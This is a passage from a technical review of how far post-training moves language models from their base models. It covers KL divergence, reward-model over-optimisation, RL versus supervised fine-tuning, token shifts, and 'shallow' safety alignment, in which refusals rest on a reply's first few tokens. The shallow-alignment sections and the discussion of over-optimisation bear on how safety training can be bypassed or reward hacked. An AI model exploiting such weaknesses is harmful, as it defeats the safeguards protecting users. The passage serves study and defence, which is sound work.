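The KL divergence from the starting model rose throughout reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, it grew approximately with the square of the number of steps. Each update starts where the last one finished, so updates in a consistent direction accumulate. Best-of-n sampling always draws its samples from the starting model, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. How far reinforcement learning moves a model therefore depends a good deal on when the developer stops training.

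Gao and colleagues then varied the penalty. At a given KL, a stronger penalty raised the small reward model's score but did not measurably improve the true reward, so its effect on true reward was like that of stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. In the test by Laidlaw and colleagues, a run without a penalty finished far below its starting score. The two results are compatible, because a developer could have stopped that run sooner. *Catastrophic Goodhart* showed that, with heavy-tailed rewards, over-optimisation can in principle occur even when the model stays close to its starting point.

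Even the runs without a penalty used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model from its own recent version. This slows the growth of KL from the starting model but doesn't cap it. Gao and colleagues did not know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty.

How many nats are worth spending? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, argue that it depends on the amount of preference data. They assume that true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that a fraction p of all possible replies is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats, they prove that:

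gain in true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The part with K is the same square-root limit as before. The part with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies and give no information about the rest. The most anyone can do is pick the best of those 2M, and the expected maximum of 2M normal draws grows very slowly with M. With 300,000 comparisons, the second limit becomes the tighter one at about 13 nats, even if every reply in the data is relevant to every prompt.

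In the experiments, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. With the smallest reward model and noiseless labels, the best achievable gain followed √(ln M) with an R² of 0.992 (R² is the share of the variation that a fitted curve accounts for). ln M fit almost as well, at 0.990, while √M reached only 0.803. The evidence for slow growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

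Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled replies, but did not train any language model against the reward models. Their result suggests that a model needs to move only a modest distance from its starting point to get the benefit of the preference data. Reinforcement learning may well move it further, because it can also change the model in ways that don't affect reward. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling did.

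### Learning from the model's own samples

If the penalty does so little, something else must explain why many RLHF runs stay fairly close to their starting model. The newer explanation is that RLHF trains the model on replies it writes itself, which researchers call on-policy training. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce replies that the model produces, so it has practically no chance to reinforce those the model would almost never write. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, pulls the model towards each example reply, however improbable that reply was beforehand.

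In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, using no KL penalty. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small tuned model, on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For reinforcement learning they mostly used GRPO, which samples a group of replies to each prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. They trained dozens of models with each method, varying the settings, and tested them on unrelated tasks. Reinforcement learning hardly changed performance on those tasks as the new skill improved, while supervised fine-tuning caused a large loss of older abilities (catastrophic forgetting) for the same improvement.

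They then looked for a quantity that would predict the forgetting. To run enough experiments, they used a toy problem in which a small network had learned to classify digits as odd or even and to recognise items of clothing. They trained it further on the digits and measured how much of the clothing task it forgot. KL(start || tuned), measured on the new task alone, predicted the forgetting with an R² of 0.96. KL in the reverse direction reached 0.93, while measures of how far the weights had moved reached at most 0.58. For the language models, KL(start || tuned) predicted forgetting less well, with an R² of 0.71.

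Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effect of distance from that of the algorithm on the toy problem, where they could calculate which correct labels lay closest to the network's existing outputs. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. On the science questions, they compared four training methods and found that using the model's own samples mattered, but learning from wrong answers as well as right ones did not.

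Shenfeld and colleagues support this with a theorem that reinforcement learning converges to the closest successful model the network can represent. The theorem requires a condition on the set of representable models that neural networks generally do not meet, and they present it as an explanation of a tendency. When the reward is 1 or 0, the closest distribution that is always right consists of the starting model's correct replies, scaled up as in the previous section. For a model that is right 20% of the time, that distribution is only −ln 0.2, or 1.61 nats, away.

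Shenfeld and colleagues also correct a popular piece of evidence for superficial change, other researchers' report that reinforcement learning alters only a small share of a model's weights. In Shenfeld and colleagues' runs, this happened because a low-precision number format rounded very small updates to zero. With a more precise format, performance was identical and the changes were no longer sparse.

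In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about on-policy data with tuned Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then tested it on the other tasks, on competition mathematics and on two sets of safety prompts. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the puzzles, supervised fine-tuning raised its puzzle accuracy by 25.5 percentage points but lowered its scores elsewhere by an average of 36.4 points. GRPO raised puzzle accuracy by 60.4 points with no loss elsewhere. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following.

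They also tested how fresh the samples need to be. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers written by the starting model, which they call Self-SFT, still caused severe forgetting. Most of the forgetting disappeared when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. These results are hard to reconcile with the theorem, which says that the starting model's correct answers are already the closest target. Perhaps repeated training on a fixed set pulls the model towards those particular texts rather than the wider distribution they came from.

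Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting across their experiments, a weaker link than Shenfeld and colleagues had found. Some individual results did not fit this pattern.

| Starting model and training task | Method | KL(start \|\| tuned) | Average loss on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | Self-SFT | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | SFT on another model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |
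| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | GRPO | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic puzzles | SFT on another model's answers | 1,254.7 | 24.2 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic puzzles | GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 |

For each model and task, GRPO moved the model the least and caused the smallest loss in performance. But the Llama model moved 70.6 nats on the puzzles without any forgetting, while the Qwen model moved 3.0 nats and lost 14 points. Readers can't infer much about what a model has lost from its KL figure without also knowing the task and the method.

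Both studies started from models that had already been through alignment training. They show that further reinforcement learning can leave a tuned model mostly unchanged, but they did not measure its distance from the base model. Chen and colleagues also found in a simulation that a model trained with reinforcement learning begins to forget when the new task is far from anything it already does.

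### Training without the penalty

Some developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty because they think the model has to move far from its starting point. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, treats the penalty as unnecessary because a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning can diverge significantly from where it started. The recipe applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model Qwen2.5-32B and raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from near zero to 50%. The passage arguing against the penalty gives no KL figure, so it is evidence of what practitioners believe and do, but little evidence of how much the model changed.

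An automatic check of the final answer also replaced the reward model, so there were no reward-model errors for a penalty to guard against. Collapse was still a danger, and in early runs with standard algorithms the sampled answers to some questions became nearly identical. *DAPO* addressed this by loosening the limit on individual updates, so that the probability of a rare token could rise by up to 28% in one round instead of the usual 20%. Korbak and colleagues had credited the KL penalty with preventing this kind of collapse, but in *DAPO* the looser limit was enough.

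A limit on each round does not limit the total change over a run, since sixteen consecutive increases of 28% raise a token's probability from 1% to 52%.

Reasoning models move far from their starting models even though on-policy training tends to stay close to its start. This is partly because the theorem concerns the closest model that succeeds, and on a hard task even that model may be some distance from the start. Total divergence also grows with the length of the reply. The recipe in *DAPO* allows about 16,000 tokens before it penalises a reply for length, and at 0.01 nats per token, a reply of that length adds up to 160 nats.

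The usual arguments for premise 1, that the tuned model's output distribution is close to the base model's, fit RLHF best, so they are weaker for current models, which also go through other kinds of training. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also uses the model's own samples, but it may run for a long time with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning neither uses the model's own samples nor has such a penalty. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, it moved a Llama model 61.1 nats on instruction following, while GRPO moved it 2.6. If base models behave similarly, much of the distance between a tuned model and its base arises before RLHF begins.

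## How far released models have been measured to move

A KL figure from an RLHF run usually gives the distance from the model produced by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so it leaves out the changes SFT made, which can be most of the total. The developers of Olmo 3, a family of language models, published a copy after each stage of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much the replies to a single prompt varied in meaning at each stage. In Think, a version that reasons at length before it answers, SFT removed 62% of the base model's variety. DPO removed another 4 percentage points and reinforcement learning restored 4, so a comparison with the SFT model would have shown no net change in variety.

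Some changes happen mainly after SFT. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four small models with SFT and then with either DPO or reinforcement learning, and tested them after each stage. The rate at which the models agreed with stereotypes about social groups rose from under 0.4 to over 0.8, mostly during SFT. SFT also caused most of the drop in their accuracy on TruthfulQA. But their tendency to reveal private information that a user had asked them to protect rose mainly in the later stage.

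A distance measured from a "base" model can also leave out earlier post-training. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of Qwen3-8B, and the smoothed KL divergence from the reference model stayed below 0.004 throughout. They call Qwen3-8B a base model because their training started from it, but its developer had already post-trained it, so the figure does not include the distance from the pretrained model.

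### Measuring from the base model

A researcher needs the weights of both the base model and the tuned model to measure the full distance between them, so people outside the company cannot measure it for most closed models. The replies used in the measurement must come from the tuned model, and the distance on harmful requests must be measured separately.

The measured divergence depends on the prompt format and sampling settings. Tuned models expect a chat template, a set of markers around each turn of the conversation, which may be unusual text for a base model. Developers often restrict sampling to a model's most probable tokens. If the tuned model can still pick a token that this cut-off removes from the base model, the KL divergence is infinite.

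*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two. It can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, at any one position, which keeps extreme values from dominating an average. But the score is about the same whether a token's probability rises to near certainty from one in a thousand or from one in a trillion.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, started from a true base model, Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained one copy by SFT on a larger model's correct solutions to mathematics problems, and another by reinforcement learning on the same problems, with a reward for correct answers. They then measured each copy's KL divergence from the base model on a mathematics test and an instruction-following test.

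| Model | KL, mathematics | KL, instructions | Score, mathematics | Score, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0 | 60.4 | 69.2 |
| After SFT | 0.372 | 0.283 | 77.2 | 41.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.084 | 0.019 | 87.8 | 70.0 |

The copy trained with reinforcement learning moved less than the SFT copy and improved more. The KL figures are small enough that they may be per-token averages, in which case the total over a 300-token reply to an instruction is about 85 nats after SFT and 6 after reinforcement learning. Even 6 nats is further than best-of-64 sampling would move a model. Both copies were trained only on mathematics. A released assistant goes through several kinds of training, so it has probably moved further.

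### Looking up each token's rank

The best-known figures for released assistants come from a simpler measure. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared three tuned models of 7 billion parameters with their base models. Their method has four steps:

1. Give the tuned model an instruction and let it write a whole reply, taking its most probable token each time.
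2. At each position, give the base model the instruction and the reply so far.
3. Sort the base model's vocabulary by probability and find the rank of the token that the tuned model chose.
4. Label the position unshifted if the rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is 4 or worse.

For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, which Meta had tuned with SFT and RLHF, 77.7% of positions over 1,000 examples were unshifted and 14.5% were marginal, which leaves 7.8% shifted. The other two pairs were Llama 2 7B with Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B with Mistral 7B Instruct, whose tuned models had only SFT. Lin and colleagues put the shifted share at 5% to 7% for all three pairs, slightly below the 7.8% implied by their figures for the Llama chat model.

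Most shifted tokens set the tone or layout of a reply, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember", or the "1" that opens a numbered list. Tokens that stated facts were mostly unshifted. In one reply, for example, the base model also ranked the answer, "Chihuahua", first. Words that introduce a refusal or a warning, such as "sorry" and "cannot", also shifted often. Lin and colleagues count these as style, but "cannot" can determine whether the user gets an answer.

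Agreement between the two models grew as replies went on. After about five tokens, the tuned model's chosen token had an average rank better than 5 among the base model's predictions. This is partly due to the method, because the base model is given everything the tuned model has written so far. By the middle of a reply, it only has to continue in the existing style. Given the instruction alone, it might have repeated the question or made up another one.

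A token's rank can also stay the same while its probability changes a lot. If the base model gives its most likely token a probability of 30% and the tuned model gives the same token 99%, the position counts as unshifted, but KL(tuned || base) there is at least 1.14 nats. That is about as much as it took to cut compliance from 68.6% to 0.1% in the earlier example.

### Testing the superficial alignment hypothesis

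The token ranks became the main early evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, *LIMA*'s claim that pretraining supplies almost all of a model's abilities and alignment teaches it which formats to use. *LIMA* supported this claim indirectly, by showing that 1,000 examples were enough to produce a good assistant. Lin and colleagues compared the models' predictions directly. They also tried replacing alignment training with URIAL, a method that gives a base model a system prompt and as few as three fixed example replies. In their tests, base models prompted this way could match or beat Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat.

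*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* counts a change as superficial if the base model can learn it from the chat model by changing only its output layer. The paper's results for Llama 2 7B can be compared with URIAL and with fine-tuning on *LIMA*'s examples.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Harmful replies to harmful requests | School mathematics | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
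| Base | 66% | 3.7% | 34% |
| Base after *LIMA* fine-tuning | 84% | 5.8% | 42% |
| Base with URIAL prompt | 7% | 4.9% | 41% |
| Base with new output layer | 0% | 14.0% | 66% |
| Chat | 0% | 23.0% | 68% |

So most of what alignment added to this model was superficial in this sense, though almost half of the gain in mathematics was not.

The *LIMA* row shows that fine-tuning on those examples made the base model more likely to give a harmful reply, presumably because they taught it to answer questions and contained too few refusals. This is evidence against treating safety as part of a general assistant style, since a model can learn an assistant's format without learning what to decline.

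"Superficial" here refers to depth in the network, so a superficial change can still be large. The output layer of Llama 2 7B has about 131 million weights, and it was trained on the chat model's full probability distributions.

### Reasoning and reinforcement learning

The early comparisons covered models that answer straight away. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek R1 with 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models. It counted the positions where the larger model's most likely token differed from a smaller model's.

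Disagreement between an ordinary tuned model and a base model decreased as the reply went on, as Lin and colleagues had found. Disagreement between the large reasoning model and a small base or ordinary tuned model fell to about 20% and then rose again to about 30%. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability is less superficial than instruction following. The difference in size alone cannot explain the rise, because a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model disagreed with the large one much less from the first token on.

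Many of the tokens on which the models disagree seem stylistic, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". They tend to come at the start of a sentence, where disagreement was around 40%. It fell to about 15% within a few tokens. But "wait" can lead the model to recheck its work, so a token that carries no information can still affect the answer.

Zhang and colleagues applied the token-rank method to models trained with SFT and with reinforcement learning on similar reasoning data. Reinforcement learning shifted far fewer tokens than SFT, which fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that it keeps a model closer to its starting point. The Llama 2 figures are for comparison.

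| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT and RLHF (Llama 2 7B Chat) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| SFT on reasoning data | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO on reasoning data | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

Only the Llama row measures the full change from a pretrained model. Zhang and colleagues started from models that had already been post-trained, so the other two rows show the effect of one further round. Many of the tokens that shifted after SFT came from the wording of the tasks, such as "requested" and "allowed", while those that shifted after GRPO were more often words like "count" and "sum".

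Meng and colleagues found the same contrast starting from a true base model, Qwen2.5-32B. They compared it with two models that other teams had trained from it by reinforcement learning, one with the DAPO recipe and one with a more conservative recipe called SimpleRL. The divergence from the base model was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. A copy trained by SFT diverged at many more positions.

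Where the distributions differed a lot, the most likely token after training was already among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL.

How far a model moves depends on the training method. *Rebellious Student* (2026) tested a variant of reinforcement learning on 30 mathematics problems that the starting model solved in at most two of eight attempts. At positions where the trained and starting models differed strongly, the variant was over ten times as likely as the other methods to have turned a token with a starting probability below one in a thousand into the most likely choice. Reinforcement learning can therefore promote tokens that the starting model would almost never have written, even if common methods rarely do.

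### Fewer different replies

Tuned models look much less like their base models when researchers sample many replies to the same prompt. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, describe the difference with a branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens a model has at each step. If H is the entropy of a model's replies in nats (a measure of how unpredictable they are) and N is their length in tokens, then:

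branching factor = exp(H/N)

A model that always chose among five equally likely tokens would have a branching factor of 5. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, alignment typically divided the branching factor by between 2 and 5. At the start of a reply, it could fall by as much as tenfold, from 12 to 1.2. If the base model's 12 opening tokens were equally likely, that drop would make KL(tuned || base) equal to ln(12/1.2), or 2.3 nats, for a single token.

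The effective number of different N-token replies is the branching factor raised to the power N, so halving the branching factor reduces the effective number of 100-token replies by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

Yang and colleagues doubt that alignment changes a model fundamentally. When they began a base model's reply with a few words in the style of an assistant, its branching factor fell quickly as well. They suggest that alignment steers a model toward predictable continuations that the base model could already produce, which makes the narrowing compatible with the superficial alignment hypothesis. But without those opening words, a base model also produces many other continuations that the tuned model almost never does.

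The Olmo 3 study shows which kinds of training narrow the variety of a model's replies. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 replies per prompt on 15 tasks and converted each reply into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measured variety as the average distance between embeddings. Besides Think, they tested Instruct, which answers directly, and RL-Zero, a group of models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

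| Version of Olmo 3 | Change at SFT (points) | Change at DPO (points) | Change at reinforcement learning (points) | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

Think's SFT data came from only two other models, which probably explains its steep loss of variety. Instruct's SFT stage started from Think's SFT model, and Instruct's broader data restored some of that variety. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety but learned less about being an assistant. An AI judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97% for Think and Instruct.

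The narrowing is easy to miss in the text itself because the stories became more similar in meaning while their wording became more varied. On story prompts, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while the score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model was right on 56% of attempts and Think on 93%, so Think gave fewer wrong answers that could differ from one another. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only correct replies. They found that 83% of the loss remained on instruction following and 38% on short programming tasks.

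*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) cites work by West and Potts, who found that base models consistently beat their tuned versions at tasks that require varied output, namely generating random numbers and playing games that reward unpredictability.

The variety of a model's answers also helps show whether it has returned to its base model or has only stopped refusing. If it no longer refuses but still gives 16 nearly identical answers to a harmless question, it has not returned to its base model.

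### How a few tokens change a long reply

Two models can agree on most tokens and still write very different replies, because each token becomes part of the context for the next. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* gives an example in which a customer buys 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen small cheesecakes at $55. The base model opens with a heading, adds the three prices together and answers $203. The chat model opens with "To find the total cost", multiplies each price by the number of dozens and correctly answers $694.

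When fed the chat model's reply, the base model would have produced a different token at only 15 positions. The first was the opening word, where it would have started with the heading. After "To find", its tokens match most of the reply, including much of the arithmetic. Near the end, however, it would have produced an 8 instead of the chat model's 6, which would have made the total $894. A count of shifted tokens gives that digit the same weight as a change from "solve" to "find".

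The same effect is easy to put into numbers. Take a 300-token reply that the tuned model is almost certain to write. Suppose the base model gives the tuned model's token a probability of 95% at 285 positions and 5% at the other 15. The two models then have the same favourite token at 95% of positions. But the base model's probability of writing the whole reply is:

0.95^285 · 0.05^15 ≈ 10^−26

The log-ratio between the two models is about 60 nats, and the 15 disputed tokens contribute 45 of them.

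Meng and colleagues swapped tokens between two models to test how much the differences in their token distributions matter. One model wrote solutions to problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Wherever the two distributions differed by more than a set amount, the other model chose the token, and the first model continued from there.

| Model writing the reply | Model choosing at disputed positions | Tokens changed per reply | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
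|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | *DAPO* | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| *DAPO* | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Replacing about 38 of the base model's tokens per reply with the SimpleRL model's choices gave it the full benefit of SimpleRL's training, and replacing about 29 of the SimpleRL model's tokens with the base model's choices removed that benefit. Most of the base model's substitutes looked reasonable, and a human reader would often have considered them interchangeable with the originals. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, so the benefit did not depend on any one token.

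Li and colleagues used the same effect to save computation. A large reasoning model wrote the first few tokens of a sentence and a small model finished it. Across four sets of difficult questions, this kept 86% to 100% of the large model's performance with 30% to 50% less computation.

Meng and colleagues had to run both models at every token to find where they disagreed. Their swaps show that the effect of training can depend on a small share of tokens, but the team did not change the weights or measure how much further training it would take to undo that effect.

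## Why the safety change concentrates in the first words of a reply

Meng and colleagues found that a few dozen tokens scattered through a solution can account for most of the benefit of reasoning training. Refusals depend on even fewer tokens, most of them at the start of the reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this pattern shallow safety alignment, meaning that alignment training changed the base model's output distribution mainly over the first few tokens, just enough to produce a basic refusal.

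### Stock openings

Qi and colleagues used HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, and had GPT-4 judge whether each reply was harmful. They tested two tuned 7-billion-parameter models, Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat and Google's Gemma 7B IT, along with their base models. The tuned models refuse in stock phrases. Llama began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable".

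If a tuned model's safety depends mostly on the first words of its reply, a base model that starts with the same words should behave much like it. Qi and colleagues tested this by giving base models the start of a refusal and letting them write the rest.

| Opening supplied | Harmful replies, Llama 2 7B base | Harmful replies, Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
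| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The tuned models, with no opening supplied, gave harmful replies to 0% (Llama) and 2.1% (Gemma) of the requests. With the longest opening, then, the base models were about as safe as the tuned ones. (The 68.6% is the compliance rate in the running example of the earlier sections.)

The wording of the opening matters. After "I apologize" alone, about one reply in seven was still harmful, presumably because many kinds of text can follow an apology. Adding "but I cannot" makes the opening a refusal. A base model's training data contains many refusals, and people who refuse rarely comply in the next sentence. The low rates don't mean that the base models wrote good refusals, since a rambling reply with no harmful content also counts as harmless.

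The control shows that alignment training could make a model safe on these requests by changing only how its replies begin. Qi and colleagues compared the tuned and base models further into the reply to find out whether training had worked this way.

### Divergence at each position

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" measured KL(tuned || base) for the next token at each position, given the request and the text so far. The text came from harmful answers to 330 harmful requests, written by a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had lost its safeguards. In both the Llama and Gemma families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. So when a reply doesn't begin as a refusal, the tuned model's later text stays close to the base model's.

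Summing the figures does not give the KL divergence for whole replies, because neither model wrote those answers and the tuned model's own replies are nearly all refusals. The evidence for refusals comes from the control, in which the base models mostly continued harmlessly once they had the opening.

The difference between a tuned model and its base model would shrink somewhat over the course of almost any text, as Lin and colleagues found with ordinary instructions. To attribute the decline to safety training, one must compare it with the decline on harmless requests.

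*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) counts "base-favored tokens", those to which the base model gives a higher probability than the tuned model does. On harmful requests, the count was about 45 over the first three positions and 35 from the sixteenth on. On harmless requests, it was about 30 and 25. Both counts fell by roughly a fifth, so a good part of the decline is unrelated to safety. The gap between the two counts is specific to harmful requests, and it narrowed from 15 tokens to 10.

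This comparison paired the base model of Llama 3.1 with the tuned model of Llama 3, an earlier release, so some of the differences may come from the change of release rather than from tuning.

### Why training leaves the later words alone

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the replies used in training. In SFT, the model imitates replies written by people, who do not naturally begin to fulfil a harmful request and then refuse midway. In RLHF, the reward model scores only the replies that the language model generates. Once nearly all of these open with a refusal, training has almost no chance to penalise what would follow a harmful opening.

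For RLHF, the formula for the optimum gives a stronger result. The optimal model gives each reply its probability under the reference model times exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β the weight of the KL penalty. Worked out one token at a time, this becomes:

π*(w | s) = π_ref(w | s) · V(s + w) / V(s)

Here s is the prompt and the reply so far, w is the next token, and V(s) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's completions of the reply. Suppose the reward depends only on whether the reply is a refusal, and s already settles this. Then V is the same whatever token comes next, so the optimal model's next-token distribution is exactly the reference model's. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, if the first word settles whether the reply is a refusal, all 1.16 nats of KL divergence fall on that word. Under these assumptions, even a perfectly trained model would differ from the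 reference model only in its distribution over the first word.

*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the gradient, which a training algorithm uses to adjust the weights. Young defines the harm information of a position as the average amount by which its token reduces the variance in how harmful the finished reply will be. Harm information summed over all positions equals the total variance. Young proves that a position's contribution to the gradient is the covariance between the expected harm once the token is known and the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that token more likely. If every possible token leaves the expected harm unchanged, the covariance is zero and the position contributes nothing to the gradient.

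The figures from the control show roughly how quickly the variance disappears. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p). For the Llama 2 base model, that variance is 0.215 before the reply begins, 0.123 after "I apologize", and 0.021 after "I apologize, but I cannot". Along this one path, five words remove nine-tenths of the variance, which leaves little for later tokens to determine.

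Young also proves that, when the weight on avoiding harm is small, the trained model's KL divergence at each position grows no faster than that position's harm information. Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well they are optimised. This conclusion goes further than the mathematics, which treats each position as if it had its own parameters. In a real network, every position shares the same parameters, so training that changes the first word can also change the fiftieth. Real reward models also score tone and detail, which later words affect.

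### The gradient in supervised fine-tuning

In RLHF the reference model is usually the SFT model, so the results above explain at most why later words stay near that model. Later words would stay near the base model only if something similar happened during SFT. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that it does, based on their analysis of the learning dynamics of SFT and DPO in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*.

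Their argument assumes that, after some position in each training reply, the base model already predicts every following token with near certainty. They call this autoregressive consistency. More exactly, for any small number ε, there is a position after which the base model gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. They assume this for both refusals and harmful replies.

A token that the model already predicts with near certainty contributes little to training. In SFT, the gradient on the correct token's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The size is 0.99 for a token at 1% and only 0.01 for a token at 99%. Lyu and colleagues state as a proposition that when SFT or DPO begins from a base model with autoregressive consistency, the gradient comes mainly from the early positions, before the base model has become confident. They extend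 this to a whole training run. If the steps are small enough, later positions stay predictable after each update, so they continue to contribute little, and the model's predictions there end up close to where they started.

Lyu and colleagues tested the assumption on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful reply. For Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability that the base model gave the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. They say this supports only a soft version of the assumption, and point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings would work.

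It is well short of near certainty, however. The theorem's bound on how strongly a later next-token distribution responds to the weights is proportional to √(2ε). When ε is 0.5, that factor is 1, so the bound no longer shows that the response is small. A token at 50% still gets a push of 0.5, about half of what an unexpected opening word gets, and a refusal has many more later tokens than opening ones. The average may combine nearly certain tokens with open choices, in which case the argument would apply to the nearly certain ones. The theorem explains why SFT should change the opening words more, but it does not establish that the later ones barely change.

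Young's explanation allows the later words to be entirely unpredictable as long as they cannot change whether the reply is harmful, while Lyu and colleagues' explanation requires those words to be predictable, whatever they mean.

Bach and colleagues offer a third explanation, which does not depend on the reply's content. They argue that early tokens receive a stronger signal because every later prediction depends on them, while the signal from later tokens weakens as it passes through a longer context. If that were the main cause, any fine-tuning should concentrate its changes in the opening. Training on long reasoning apparently does not, since *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* measured disagreement that rose again later in the reply. The weakening may contribute, but it cannot be the full explanation.

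The preference data may add to the effect. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues cut the replies in preference datasets short at various points and trained reward models and DPO models on what remained. They found that the signal distinguishing preferred replies is often in the early tokens. Such data gives a reward model less training signal about what comes later.

### Which words change

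Bach and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the tuned and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests and found about 1.8 nats at early positions and 0.5 at later ones. That fits the pattern, but 0.5 nats per token is not close to zero. If the first three tokens have 1.8 nats each, the next eleven at 0.5 add up to about as much. Over a long reply, most of the total divergence would be in the later text, even though the divergence per token is far higher at the start.

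Much of that later divergence seems to have little to do with harm. The most frequent base-favored tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words, and few were harmful in themselves. Alignment training evidently changed preferences across the ordinary vocabulary, which is expected, since it also teaches tone and layout. Some base-favored tokens would remain even if safety training had been flawless, because probabilities add up to one and any model that differs from its base must give some tokens less probability than the base does. Their presence alone therefore doesn't support Bach and colleagues' interpretation of them as a sign that safety training was incomplete.

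Two studies from 2026 measure the divergence separately for each type of token. Both compare a reasoning model with the same model given safety instructions in its prompt. They therefore locate the changes that the instructions cause, which may differ from those that alignment training makes to a base model.

In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-0.6B and 500 harmful requests, and found that the divergence peaked within the first 10 tokens and declined after the 30th. It was highest on words that typically open a compliant reply and on formatting markers, such as those for titles and bold type. These tokens stood out even after accounting for their position.

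Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026, *EOPSA*) found that about 8% of tokens accounted for more than 80% of the divergence, and sorted those tokens by what the change did. Some changes turned the reply towards caution, for instance by replacing "The" with "But" or "Wait". However, 71.0% of the tokens in this group, with 51.7% of its divergence, had no bearing on safety. They were function words, task-specific changes of vocabulary, or places where both copies preferred the same token with different confidence. So at least 41% of all the divergence was irrelevant to safety, even though the requests raised safety issues. A high KL divergence on harmful requests can therefore overstate how much a model's safety behaviour has changed.

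### Reasoning models

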